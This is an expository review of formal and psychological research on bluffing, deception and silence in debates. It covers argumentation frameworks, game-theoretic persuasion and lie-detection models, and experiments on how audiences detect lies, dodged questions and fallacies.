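Dung was studying how people and computers can reason with conflicting arguments. The rule makes sense for that purpose, because an unattacked argument deserves acceptance if the diagram contains every relevant argument. But the rule is unreliable when someone draws the diagram from a debate transcript, where an objection may be missing because nobody dared to raise it.

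Matt and Toni, in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on the Notion of Argument Strength in Abstract Argumentation*, replace the labels with a number between 0 and 1. To find the strength of an argument, they imagine a game in which a proponent picks a set of arguments that includes it and an opponent picks a set to attack with, neither seeing the other's choice. The proponent scores 0 if his own set contains a conflict and 1 if the opponent's set fails to attack it. Otherwise he scores

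½ [1 + *p*/(*p* + 1) − *o*/(*o* + 1)],

where *p* is the number of attacks from his set on the opponent's and *o* is the number in the other direction. The strength of the argument is the average score that he can guarantee by playing as well as possible.

When only A and B are available, the opponent picks B. The proponent cannot attack and is attacked once, so he scores a quarter. When C is also available, the proponent picks both A and C, each side makes one attack, and he scores a half.

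| Arguments raised | Dung's verdict on A | Strength of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | accept | 1 |
| A and B | reject | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | accept | 0.5 |

Matt and Toni prove that an argument has a strength of 1 if and only if nothing attacks it. They also observe that people in a debate usually concentrate on a few important arguments and ignore many others, so a score of 1 may only mean that nobody replied. In one of their examples, a debate about capital punishment with seven arguments from the website Debatepedia, four arguments score 1, including the bare assertion that life imprisonment without parole is no more compassionate than execution. The case for capital punishment scores about 0.17, because the opponent does best by raising only the two objections that nobody has answered.

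This measure also lowers an argument's score even when the argument survives a challenge, whereas in the payoff model a claim gained credit for surviving one. The councillor's argument falls from 1 to 0.5 even though she has answered the objection. An argument with one attacker always stays below 0.75, however many replies its defenders find. An opponent could therefore lower any argument's score with a worthless objection, so the measure rewards bluffs by the challenger as well as bluffs the challenger ignores.

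### The flat in Rome

In *Heuristics in Argumentation*, Riveret, Prakken and colleagues add a judge who may not accept what the parties say, and they let arguments cost money. In their example, John has bought a flat in Rome for a symbolic 10 euros, and the tenant, Rex, has two years left on his rental agreement with the previous owner. Another buyer will pay John 300,000 euros if Rex leaves. Rex pays 500 euros a month and would pay at least 600 elsewhere, so the case is worth 2,400 euros to him. The law in the example protects an existing tenant if the previous owner gave the flat away or if the flat is worth less than 150,000 euros.

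John sues, and five arguments are available. The percentage is the chance that the judge accepts the argument's premises.

- A (John, 60%): I paid for the flat, so it was not a gift and the rental agreement has lapsed.
- B (Rex, 70%): The flat is worth only 120,000 euros, so the agreement holds.
- C (Rex, 40%): A symbolic price makes it a gift.
- D (John, 30%): I will pay the previous owner 210,000 euros within ten days, which makes it a sale of a flat worth more than 150,000.
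- E (John, 60%): A notary's deed recorded a sale.

D answers B, and E answers C. If Rex raises both of his arguments and John says nothing more, John wins only if the judge accepts A and rejects both B and C. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 10.8%, so the case has an expected value of 32,400 euros to him. If John uses D and wins, he must pay the 210,000 and keeps only 90,000.

| Course of the argument | John's chance of winning | Expected value to John | Expected value to Rex |
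|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 180,000 | −480 |
| A, then B and C | 10.8% | 32,400 | 1,882 |
| A, then B and C, then E | 15.1% | 45,360 | 1,674 |
| The same, then C again | 10.8% | 32,400 | 1,882 |
| A, then B and C, then D and E | 25.7% | 23,134 | 1,166 |
| The same, then C again | 18.4% | 16,524 | 1,519 |

To find the best strategies, Riveret and colleagues work backwards from the possible endings. Rex should raise B and C together. John can then stop, or he can offer E, in which case Rex repeats C and takes away what E had gained. Either way John ends up with 32,400 euros. (The paper's written-out sum for this figure contains a slip, since it multiplies 0.1836 by 90,000, which gives 16,524. The right product is 0.108 × 300,000.)

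John has a reply to B that would improve his chance of winning, but he never makes it because it would lose him most of the prize. A judge who took silence for assent would wrongly conclude that John agrees the flat is worth 120,000 euros.

The rules of the exchange can also cause silence. If each player could make only one argument at a time, Rex would raise B and John would withdraw, ending the game before Rex could mention C. By the same calculation, the case would then be worth 54,000 euros to John, even though nothing about the flat has changed.

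This model handles an unanswered argument better than Dung's does. If Rex says nothing, John still wins only 60% of the time, because the judge may reject his premises. But the percentages are chances of acceptance and don't depend on whether John believes his premises, so a bluff has the same value as an honest argument that the judge is equally likely to accept. The model also assumes that both players know every available argument from the start, so neither can pretend to have a reply in reserve. And although the judge may reject a premise, he never thinks of an objection that the parties left out.

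### Lies, bullshit and deception

Caminada distinguishes lies, bullshit and deception. He calls a claim bullshit if the speaker doesn't know whether it is true. A deceiver gives correct information, expecting the listener to draw a conclusion the deceiver knows is wrong. In his example, someone who wants a friend to visit truthfully says that the newspaper predicts a sunny weekend. The speaker leaves out that the newspaper's forecasts are notoriously bad and that the much more reliable television forecast is for rain. This works because people draw provisional conclusions that further information would overturn.

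The councillor who knows the dates comes closest to the deceiver, since both of her facts are true and she is hiding a third. But she states the inference herself instead of leaving it to the audience. She also may not know that sales at home won't rise, only that her evidence gives little reason to think they will, so in asserting the conclusion she is closer to the bullshitter. A bluff is defined by the false suggestion that the speaker could defend the point, so it can fall under any of Caminada's headings.

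On many questions, such as how long the world's oil will last, nobody can look up the truth. Caminada therefore proposes that someone knows a claim if they have an argument for it that they can defend against criticism. Suppose Alex and Bob both think that Hortis Bank will fail because of its mortgage investments, but only Bob knows that the finance minister has promised to rescue the bank and that the state can't afford to. If somebody brought up the promise, Bob could answer and Alex couldn't. Alex's claim is therefore closer to bullshit than Bob's, although they say the same thing. By this definition, a bluffer claims to know something while believing that he has no argument for it that he could defend.

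Different ways of paying people encourage different kinds of dishonesty. A financial adviser who earns commission has a reason to lie or deceive, because he gains if the client buys particular products. One who charges by the hour has no stake in what the client buys, but he has to seem knowledgeable, and he has a reason to fake expertise because the real thing takes time and money to acquire. Caminada suggests that a client who knows a small part of the adviser's field should test him on that part.

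The adviser can respond by finding out what his clients are likely to know. Caminada noticed a magazine article that opened with the supposed Chinese saying "may you live in interesting times". No such saying exists in China, but most of the magazine's readers are Westerners who believe it does. He thinks the magazine would never have taken the same risk with an English saying.

Caminada gives a more serious example from his own work with a group that warned about oil depletion. Officials often told the group that proven reserves would last 40 years, based on figures from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. According to Caminada, these figures were inflated. In the 1980s OPEC began setting production quotas in proportion to reported reserves, and nobody independently audited the reports. Saddam Hussein's Iraq raised its figure to a round 100 billion barrels and later to 112.5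 billion. Almost everyone the group met knew the 40-year argument, but hardly anyone knew this objection to it.

Raising the objection did not help much. Many of the officials were economists who couldn't assess claims about oil production, and they assumed that anyone who disagreed with the consensus was probably wrong. Caminada found this frustrating but quite rational, since people who can't judge an argument have to consider that someone may be trying to deceive them. He is not a neutral witness, and he describes a personal experience without modeling it, but his account shows how a careful judge can reject a good challenge.

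### A debate game for dishonest players

In *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, Sakama (2012) defines a formal game in which players may use false or inaccurate arguments to win, and discusses how opponents might detect them. The version in *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (2013) represents each player's beliefs as facts and rules. Players take turns, each new claim must defeat the previous one, and a player who can't reply loses. Players also add what they hear to their own information and drop rules that the opponent has undermined.

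In Sakama's example, a prosecutor says that a suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defence objects that it was too dark to see. The prosecutor has no honest answer. He could say that the witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment. He knows that the light was broken, but the defence knows nothing about it.

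A player can build arguments only from his own facts and rules and those the opponent has stated, so the prosecutor can't invent a second witness. But he can ignore an exception he knows about when he applies the rule that a light makes it possible to see. Sakama's dishonest player is therefore much more like a bluffer than a fabricator.

Sakama sorts claims by how they relate to the speaker's own beliefs:

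| Type of claim | What the speaker believes |
|---|---|
| Credible | The conclusion is true, for the reason given |
| Misleading | The conclusion is true, but for a different reason |
| Incredible | The conclusion holds on some consistent readings of the speaker's information but not on all |
| Incorrect | The speaker has no grounds to believe the conclusion, but it could be consistent with his beliefs |
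| False | The conclusion contradicts the speaker's beliefs |

A player is honest if all of his claims are credible. By these definitions, the prosecutor's claim is incorrect but not false, because he has information that the light he is relying on was broken, but not that it was dark. Sakama recommends that a player make a credible claim if he has one, then an incredible one, then an incorrect one, and a false one only as a last resort.

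Misleading claims do not appear in this ranking because Sakama considers them useless for winning. Someone who believes the conclusion for another reason can always make a credible argument from that reason instead. This is true in the game but may not be in front of an audience. A long, technical study of parking may have convinced the councillor that sales will rise. The story about the next town is worse evidence, but it is easier to follow and more likely to win the vote.

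Sakama also shows that every claim in the game is credible if neither player's own rules rely on the absence of information, as "not guilty, because there is no evidence" does. Dishonesty is possible only when players draw conclusions that something unsaid could overturn. Caminada's deceiver also depends on such conclusions. A second general result is that an honest player wins if she knows everything her opponent knows and more, so such a player has no reason to be dishonest.

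The condition is demanding because opponents usually each know something the other doesn't, as when the prosecutor knows about the light and the defence knows that it was dark. Less is known about what happens outside the theorem's conditions. *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* reports simulations of a related game in which agents estimate what their opponents know. Dishonest arguments changed the chances of winning, but the simulations did not show how the result depended on the agents' starting positions.

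Sakama's result about the better-informed player also depends on having no judge. The game ends when someone runs out of replies, so a sound reply always counts. Before an audience, the defence might learn that the light was broken, say so, and still lose because the prosecutor sounds more certain. Riveret and colleagues model a judge who can make mistakes, but not what the speakers believe. *Judges In Argumentation Games* (1998) had already noted that a judge's knowledge may differ from the players', that players or judges may be dishonest, and that a judge may or may not take the players' honesty into account, but it worked through only a few simple cases.

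## What a judge can infer when nobody objects

A judge who can't assess an argument may still learn something from the fact that nobody challenged it. How much the judge can learn depends on whether the opponent can tell a bluff from a sound claim. In the payoff model he couldn't, so he challenged both at the same rate. If 40% of the councillor's claims were bluffs, then 40% of her unchallenged claims were bluffs too, and the judge learned nothing from his silence. Suppose instead that he challenges three quarters of her bluffs and a tenth of her sound claims. Out of 100 claims, 10 bluffs and 54 sound claims then go unchallenged, so only about 16% of the unchallenged claims are bluffs.

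To use this reasoning, the judge has to know how well informed the opponent is. Economists have studied judges who rely instead on knowing what the speakers want and what they could prove.

### Cheap talk and proof

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify. In *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents*, van Rooij and de Jaegher (2013) review Crawford and Sobel's 1982 result that cheap talk can communicate less as the interests of speaker and listener move further apart. In a zero-sum game it communicates nothing. If a sentence made the judge more likely to side with the councillor, she would say it whether or not it was true, so a judge who understands this ignores it.

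In what economists call a persuasion game, the speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener sees proof of each claim, such as a certificate or official figures. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a sophisticated listener may then learn everything relevant from a single biased speaker.

Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the seller can prove which. The buyer wants to guess the quality accurately, and the seller wants the guess to be high. If no seller offered proof, the buyer's best guess would be the average, 2.5, so sellers with a 3 or a 4 would gain by proving it. Once they do, the buyer knows that a silent seller has a 1 or a 2.

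| Qualities of the silent sellers | Buyer's best guess | Silent sellers who would gain by offering proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

This process, called unravelling, ends when every seller except the worst has disclosed, and the buyer correctly infers the worst from silence. The buyer can treat vagueness the same way, reading "at least 2" as 2. Van Rooij and de Jaegher call this a sceptical posture. A sceptical judge who hears that sales rose in the next town, but not when, assumes that the dates are bad for the councillor, so the councillor's bluff fails even if her opponent says nothing.

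### What unravelling requires

The judge has to know which way the speaker would like to mislead. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a financial adviser who may be honest or may recommend a fund because it pays him a commission. The client can't tell whether the adviser left something out deliberately. Debates usually meet this condition, since everyone knows which side each debater is on.

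Proof also has to be available. The councillor can produce last year's sales figures for the next town, but next year's figures for her own town don't exist yet. Many disputed political claims are forecasts or claims about causes, and no document settles them. Even where proof exists, it may take too long to present, or the judge may not understand it. And a judge who has never thought about the dates won't notice that they are missing.

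Finally, the judge has to know that the speaker could have given the proof. Van Rooij and de Jaegher cite Shin's 1994 finding that unravelling is extremely sensitive to doubt about what the speaker knows. Suppose that out of 100 sellers, half have no certificate, whatever their quality. These 50 have to stay silent, and their average quality is 2.5. About 25 others, with qualities of 1 and 2, can stay silent too, and the buyer can't tell them apart from the first group. His best guess about a silent seller is then about 2.2, so even a seller who could prove a 2 does better by keeping quiet. If the buyer assumed the worst anyway, he would badly undervalue the 50 sellers without certificates. A judge who was always sceptical would make the same mistake about a debater who honestly didn't know the dates.

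An opponent can partly make up for a judge's lack of sophistication. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties isn't generally enough to inform an unsophisticated listener, but that it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a rival might also be able to prove the quality of the seller's product and want the buyer's guess to be low. The rival then gains by producing the proof if the guess is too high, and the seller gains by producing it if the guess is too low, so even a buyer who infers nothing from silence ends up with the right answer.

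According to Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Lipman and Seppi (1995) found that a small amount of provable information can be enough for an equilibrium in which the listener believes one party unless the other refutes it. This is the best argument for treating silence as agreement, but it depends on an opponent who can refute a false claim and thinks the challenge is worth the risk.

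### Five towns and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein ask what a listener should conclude when there isn't time to hear everything. In the council's terms, suppose five nearby towns have closed their shopping streets, and the audience wants to close this town's street if sales rose in at least three of the five. The councillor and her opponent know all five results and can prove any of them. Neither can lie, but each cites only results that help their own side, and the audience has time to hear about only two towns. There are 32 possible combinations of results, all equally likely. The best rule gives the wrong verdict in the fewest combinations.

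Suppose only the councillor speaks, and any two successes are enough to win. The audience then decides wrongly in 10 cases, those in which exactly two towns support her. It does better to require either two successes from towns 1, 2 and 3 or successes in both 4 and 5. Any three successes include such a pair, so she never loses when she should win, and she wins when she should lose in only 4 cases. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that 4 errors is the minimum for one speaker, although Van Rooij and de Jaegher describe a rule with 5 as the best possible. If both debaters speak at the same time, citing one town each, the minimum is 5.

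The best arrangement lets the opponent reply after hearing the councillor, and it produces only 3 errors under this rule:

| She cites a rise in | He wins only if he can cite a fall in |
|---|---|
| Town 1 | Town 2 |
| Town 2 | Town 3 or 5 |
| Town 3 | Town 4 |
| Town 4 | Town 2 or 5 |
| Town 5 | Town 1 or 4 |

She wins when she should lose if sales rose only in towns 1 and 2 or only in towns 3 and 4, and she loses when she should win if they rose only in towns 1, 3 and 5. If she cites town 1 and he answers with a fall in town 3, he loses. A fall in town 3 is just as good evidence as a fall in town 2, but by not citing town 2 he has in effect admitted that sales rose there.

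People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students could reply with Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. Geography is irrelevant to the claim, but someone who answers Bangkok with Brussels may seem to be avoiding Manila. Glazer and Rubinstein say the intuition needs more experiments. They also doubt that real audiences could use anything like the table above, because ordinary language has no convenient way to state it. A rule that the reply must cite an Asian city if and only if the opponent did is easy to state, but it produces 7 errors.

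They also describe a debate with no errors at all, in which a debater doesn't have to prove what she says. The councillor names three towns where sales rose, and her opponent wins if he can prove that they fell in one of them. She is free to bluff, but if he can't disprove any of her claims, the audience can conclude that all three are true. The whole burden of proof falls on the opponent, who has to know every result. Some protocols for AI debate use a related idea and have the judge check only one disputed step.

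### One telephone call

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, model a speaker who has no opponent and can lie. The listener can check one fact and can punish a lie only by refusing the request. One of their examples is an employer who has time to call only one of an applicant's previous employers.

To adapt their smallest case with three facts, suppose an applicant has had three jobs, each of which went well or badly, and the employer wants to hire anyone who did well in at least two. There are eight equally likely types of applicant. The employer asks for the names of two jobs that went well, tosses a coin to decide which one to call about, and hires the applicant if the reference is good. Applicants with two or three good jobs are always hired, and those with none are never hired. The three types with one good job name it along with a bad one and are hired half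 the time, so the expected number of errors is 1.5 out of eight.

No rule can do better. Compare an applicant who did well in jobs 1 and 2 with one who did well only in job 1 and one who did well only in job 2. The other two can say whatever the first applicant says to get hired. A call about job 1 can't separate the first applicant from the second, and a call about job 2 can't separate the first from the third. The chances of a wrong decision about these three people must therefore add up to at least 1. There are three such trios, and each applicant with a single good job belongs to two of them, so the minimum total is 1.5.

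The coin matters because with a fixed rule, such as hiring anyone who can show that job 1 or job 2 went well, applicants know in advance which facts will count, and the employer makes at least 2 errors as a result. But even the best rule does nothing to discourage bluffing, since an applicant with one good job loses nothing by trying.

### How large a penalty has to be

With penalties, a judge can deter bluffs by checking only some of them. Suppose a bluff gains the speaker *g* if it goes unnoticed and costs her a penalty *P* if the judge catches it, which happens with probability *d*. By the same reasoning as in the payoff model, bluffing pays less than keeping quiet when

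(1 − *d*)*g* − *dP* < 0, which gives *P* > *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

To deter bluffing, the penalty has to exceed the gain if the judge catches half of all bluffs, nine times the gain if he catches one in ten, and 99 times the gain if he catches one in a hundred. The probability *d* that he catches a bluff depends on whether he checks the claim and whether he then recognises the bluff, so a judge who checks a fifth of all claims and recognises half of the bluffs among them catches one in ten.

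A single debate limits how much a speaker can lose. Suppose the councillor has a 50% chance of winning, and the judge makes her forfeit if he catches her bluffing. A small bluff that would raise her chance to 55% gains her 5 percentage points if it goes unnoticed and loses her 50 if he catches it, so he can deter such bluffs by catching slightly more than 9% of them. For a bluff that would raise her chance to 70%, he has to catch about 29%, so the most valuable bluffs need the most checking.

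The judge's mistakes also limit how large the penalty can be. If the judge wrongly condemns a share *f* of sound claims, an honest speaker who would gain *g* from such a claim will make it only if *P* is below *g*(1 − *f*)/*f*. With *d* at 10% and *f* at 2%, any penalty between 9 and 49 times the gain deters bluffs but not sound claims. If the judge condemns sound claims as often as bluffs, any penalty that deters bluffers also deters honest speakers.

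In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), where speakers can exaggerate as much as they like, communication becomes fully revealing as the penalty for lying shrinks towards zero, provided it never reaches zero. The speaker's exaggeration grows without limit in this equilibrium, but the listener can still recover the truth. This outcome harms the speaker so much that she would probably refuse to communicate if she had the choice.

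### When better detection doesn't help

As in Holm's guessing game, a speaker may respond to better detection by bluffing more. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find that the extra bluffing can cancel the whole benefit of better detection to the listener. In their example, politicians always want a war. Voters want one only if it is a good idea, and they support it if they think it is at least as likely to be good as bad. A fact-checker flags each lie with a fixed probability and never flags a true statement.

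Suppose 30 out of 90 possible wars are good. Without a fact-checker, the politicians recommend all 30, along with 30 of the 60 bad ones. Half of their recommendations are good, which is just enough for the voters to go along. If the fact-checker starts to catch some lies, an unflagged recommendation becomes more credible, so the politicians can lie more and still persuade the voters.

| Chance of flagging a lie | Bad wars they recommend | Lies flagged | Lies the voters believe |
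|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The voters support 30 bad wars in every row. They begin to benefit only when the fact-checker flags more than half of all lies, because by then the politicians are already lying about every bad war. Min and Ederer mention that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose as fact-checking increased, which fits the model but could have many other causes.

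The model assumes that the politicians commit in advance to a rate of lying and that the voters know it. If the commitment binds only some of the time, better detection can make the voters worse off. With the same numbers and a commitment that binds one time in three, the voters do better until the fact-checker flags about a quarter of lies, then drop back to where they were without a fact-checker. They drop back because unflagged recommendations, which were not credible enough to persuade them below that point, become persuasive again, and the politicians take the whole benefit. The outcome may be better without any commitment. According to Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas found in 2018 that lie detection reduces lying when speakers make no commitment, though they had to restrict what listeners believe after unexpected messages to get a single prediction.

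*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be slightly too high, say by 0.1. The listener notices a false number with a fixed probability but doesn't learn the true one. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, Balbuzanov's formula gives an equilibrium with complete honesty when this probability is between about 4% and 98%, or exactly 100%.

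The gap just below 100% arises because some speakers may want to be caught. Suppose the truth is 0 and the speaker claims 0.1. If the listener assumes the worst about anyone he catches, he estimates 0 when he catches her, the same as if she had been honest. On the rare occasions when he misses the lie, she gets the 0.1 she wants. To deter her, he has to respond to this lie with a high estimate, such as 0.8. But then a speaker whose true number is 0.7 can claim 0.1, get caught, and receive the 0.8 she wanted. At exactly 100% the listener never misses a lie, so he can safely assume the worst. Letting speakers make vague statements also closes the gap.

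If checking takes effort, some bluffing has to survive, as it did in the payoff model, because otherwise the judge would have no reason to check. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) identifies the equilibrium that is best for the listener. In it, speakers with the best facts report them truthfully, speakers with the worst facts claim to have the best ones, and the listener inspects such claims at random.

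*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a speaker who addresses many people, each of whom decides whether to verify the message. As verification becomes easier, the speaker's best message becomes less informative, because a strong claim would attract scrutiny. People who verify may still end up better informed.

### Judges who think only a step or two ahead

Most of these results assume that the listener works out the speaker's strategy, that the speaker anticipates this, and so on without end. Van Rooij and de Jaegher point out that manipulation would then never succeed in a persuasion game, which conflicts with everyday experience. They conclude that people try to manipulate one another partly because they think they are cleverer than their listeners.

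In experiments, people take only a few steps when reasoning about what others will do. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody should pick a higher number. If nobody does, then nobody should pick a number above 44 either, and the same reasoning continues down to 0. When Nagel ran the game in 1995 with groups of 14 to 16 people, the average choice was about 35.

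In the seller example, unravelling can fail when the buyer is credulous. A credulous buyer who hears "at least 2" takes it literally and guesses 3, the average of 2, 3 and 4. A seller who expects this and has a product of quality 2 will make that true but vague statement instead of giving the exact number. A buyer who thinks one step further knows that sellers do this and guesses 2. The seller's best choice therefore depends on which kind of buyer she thinks she is facing.

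Sophistication doesn't fully protect a judge. Van Rooij and de Jaegher cite Crawford (2003), in which even fully rational players can be deceived if they aren't sure the other side is equally rational. A judge who thinks the councillor may simply be telling him what she knows has to give her words some weight, and a calculating councillor can exploit that.

A speaker can also influence such a judge without leaving anything out. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the description counted lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it counted deaths, 78% preferred the gamble, although the outcomes were the same. Van Rooij and de Jaegher suggest that a word like "but" can shift a listener's point of comparison in a similar way, so a restaurant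 described as "expensive, but good" sounds more inviting than one described as "good, but expensive". Being sceptical about missing evidence doesn't protect the judge from this, because both versions contain the same facts.

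## Whether human audiences penalise overclaiming

The models in the last section start with a rule for how the judge treats speakers and predict how speakers will respond. Psychologists have instead shown people a speaker who overclaims and recorded their opinions of the speaker. Whether listeners penalise overclaiming depends mostly on whether they learn that the claim was wrong or have only the argument and the speaker's manner to go on.

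### Going by manner

A judge who knows nothing about shop sales might still hope to detect a bluff from the councillor's voice. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

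The judges correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, partly because they tended to believe people. They accepted the other 53% of the lies as true, so they were only 8 percentage points more likely to believe a truth than a lie.

The studies typically used equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the data to examine what that implies. In a debate where only 10 statements in 100 were lies, a judge with the same rates would suspect about 5 of the lies and 35 of the true statements, so seven out of eight of his suspicions would be wrong. He couldn't safely punish anyone on this basis either. To deter liars without silencing honest speakers, the penalty would have to be between about 1.1 and 1.6 times what a lie gains, by the formulas in the last section.

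Picking a shrewder judge doesn't seem to help. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later looked at individuals instead of averages and found that lie-detection scores clustered around 54%. The best score, about 75%, was no higher than the luckiest guesser would have got, and experienced judges did no better than novices.

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs away. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests both explanations in four meta-analyses. In the first, which covers 66 behaviours in 153 samples, people strongly associated lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A bluffer who speaks fluently and seems to know her subject will therefore tend to seem honest.

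Bluffs may be harder to detect than the lies in these studies in one respect and easier in another. The councillor's two statements about the next town are true, so her voice may show few signs of deception. But a bluff is part of an argument, and listeners can look for gaps in an argument in a way they can't with a stranger's account of her holiday. This makes bluffs easier to detect only if listeners look for those gaps.

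### Answering a different question

A politician who dodges a question answers a different one well and lets the audience think the answer fits. Listeners can catch this without outside knowledge because they have just heard the question. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested how often listeners notice.

In their first study, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The moderator asked the second speaker about either universal health care or illegal drug use. He gave the same answer about health care in both versions. Viewers then chose which of four questions he had been asked.

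Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% remembered the health care question, but only 39% remembered the drugs question. Many of those who didn't remember the drugs question thought the moderator had asked about health care. The answer was unambiguous. When Rogers and Norton gave its text to 48 other people, 94% matched it to health care.

Rogers and Norton told some viewers to attend to whether they liked the speakers, and others to watch whether the speakers answered the question. Among those who heard the dodge, 25% of the first group remembered the question, compared with 69% of the second. Rogers and Norton conclude that people normally listen to a stranger to decide what they think of him, and that this uses up attention they would need for checking relevance. The figures for viewers given no instructions fit this, since they were much closer to the first group's.

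People do mind a dodge when they notice it. In the second study, 243 people heard the debate as audio, and some heard the speaker give his health care answer to a question about the War on Terror. Of these, 70% remembered the question, compared with 54% of those who heard him dodge the question about drugs. The listeners also rated him from 1 to 6 for trust, liking, honesty and ability. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question, 3.28 when he dodged the drugs question (a difference small enough to be chance), and 2.75 when he dodged the War on Terror question. Among those who heard the War on Terror dodge, the ones who remembered the question liked him much less (a correlation of −0.49).

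The third study, with 275 people, is the most discouraging for an honest speaker. Viewers who saw the speaker answer the right question in the same words as before, but with pauses and many "um"s, rated him 2.78. He got 3.24 when he dodged the question fluently, almost as high as the 3.31 for a fluent and relevant answer. A debater who is asked for support she doesn't have may therefore do better with a fluent answer to a related question than with an honest attempt at the one she was asked.

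The dodge worked better in some studies than in others, although the scripts were nearly the same. The share of uninstructed listeners who remembered the drugs question was 39% in two studies, and 54% and 67% in two others. Memory is also an imperfect measure of detection, since someone may notice a dodge and forget the question a few minutes later. Rogers and Norton think their figures overstate detection, if anything, because television viewers don't get four options to choose from.

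In the fourth study, with 288 people, keeping the question's text on screen during the answer raised recall after a dodge from 39% to 88%. Some broadcasters already do this in political debates, but Rogers and Norton warn that they often shorten the question to something like "the economy", which could make dodging easier. For this method to help with bluffs, somebody would have to spot the missing premise, such as "How many families?", and the broadcaster would have to display it.

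### Knowing a foul when they see one

A Dutch research project suggests that listeners do see something wrong with bluffs, even when they let them pass. Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and their colleague Bert Meuffels tested whether ordinary people share the standards of critical discussion. Because the rules are abstract, they tested them indirectly. They wrote short dialogues in which one speaker broke a rule, along with similar dialogues in which nobody did, and asked people to rate how reasonable the remark in question was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

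Van Eemeren and Garssen report averages for 24 kinds of fallacy. These are the ones closest to bluffing:

| What the speaker does | Average rating | Rating of the sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the doubter prove the opposite | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Treats a claim as proved because nobody has disproved it | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Words a claim so that no criticism can touch it | 2.68 | 4.67 |
| Presents a claim as self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 |
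| Draws a false analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Guarantees a claim personally | 2.77 or 3.29, depending on the wording | 5.14 or 5.18 |

People disapproved of all of them. The only fallacy in the whole set to score above the midpoint of 4 was replying that the critic does the same thing, which scored 4.45. The project included replications with people from the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, and van Eemeren and Garssen describe the results as quite consistent.

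The table bears on two earlier disputes. The first was whether a debater who bluffs breaks a promise her audience thinks she made. These raters evidently expected people who argue to be reasonable, though most of them were not judging contests. The second was whether silence amounts to agreement. The raters gave one of their lowest ratings to inferring that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, yet debating judges treat a dropped argument in much the same way.

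These results don't show that the same people would catch the councillor. Van Eemeren and his colleagues deliberately chose textbook cases without loaded topics. They also pointed raters to one remark and asked whether it was reasonable, which directed their attention much as the instruction to watch for dodges did for Rogers and Norton's viewers. And a rater can see what is wrong with a false analogy in a short dialogue if the dialogue contains the relevant facts, but the councillor leaves out the date that shows what is wrong with hers.

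Van Eemeren and Garssen ask why people so often fail to notice fallacies that they reject when they see them plainly. One reason they give is that listeners presume an argument is reasonable, because someone who offers reasons seems to have thought the matter through. Another is that fallacies can be disguised, which they have tested. People found a threat more acceptable when it could pass for friendly advice. They also judged an abusive personal attack less harshly when it looked like a reply to someone posing as an expert.

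The second disguise is useful to a challenger because exposing a false expert is a legitimate objection, and an insult that resembles it can seem legitimate too. A challenger who has found no flaw in an argument can presumably misuse other standard objections in the same way, such as asking for a source or calling a sample too small. Van Eemeren and Garssen also suggest investigating a disguise that makes it hard for the other side to ask the relevant critical questions, as most of the bluffs in this report do.

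### When the error comes out

Confidence can make a speaker less credible once the audience knows for certain that the speaker was wrong. In the second of two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, the readers found the unsure witness more credible.

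The witness's mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but people seem to have used it to judge how far to trust her confidence. Psychologists call a witness well calibrated if she is sure only when she is right. Listeners can rely on such a witness's confidence, but a confident error shows that her confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had people choose between two opposing witnesses to an accident. Whom they believed depended on whether the witness had good reason to believe what she said, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

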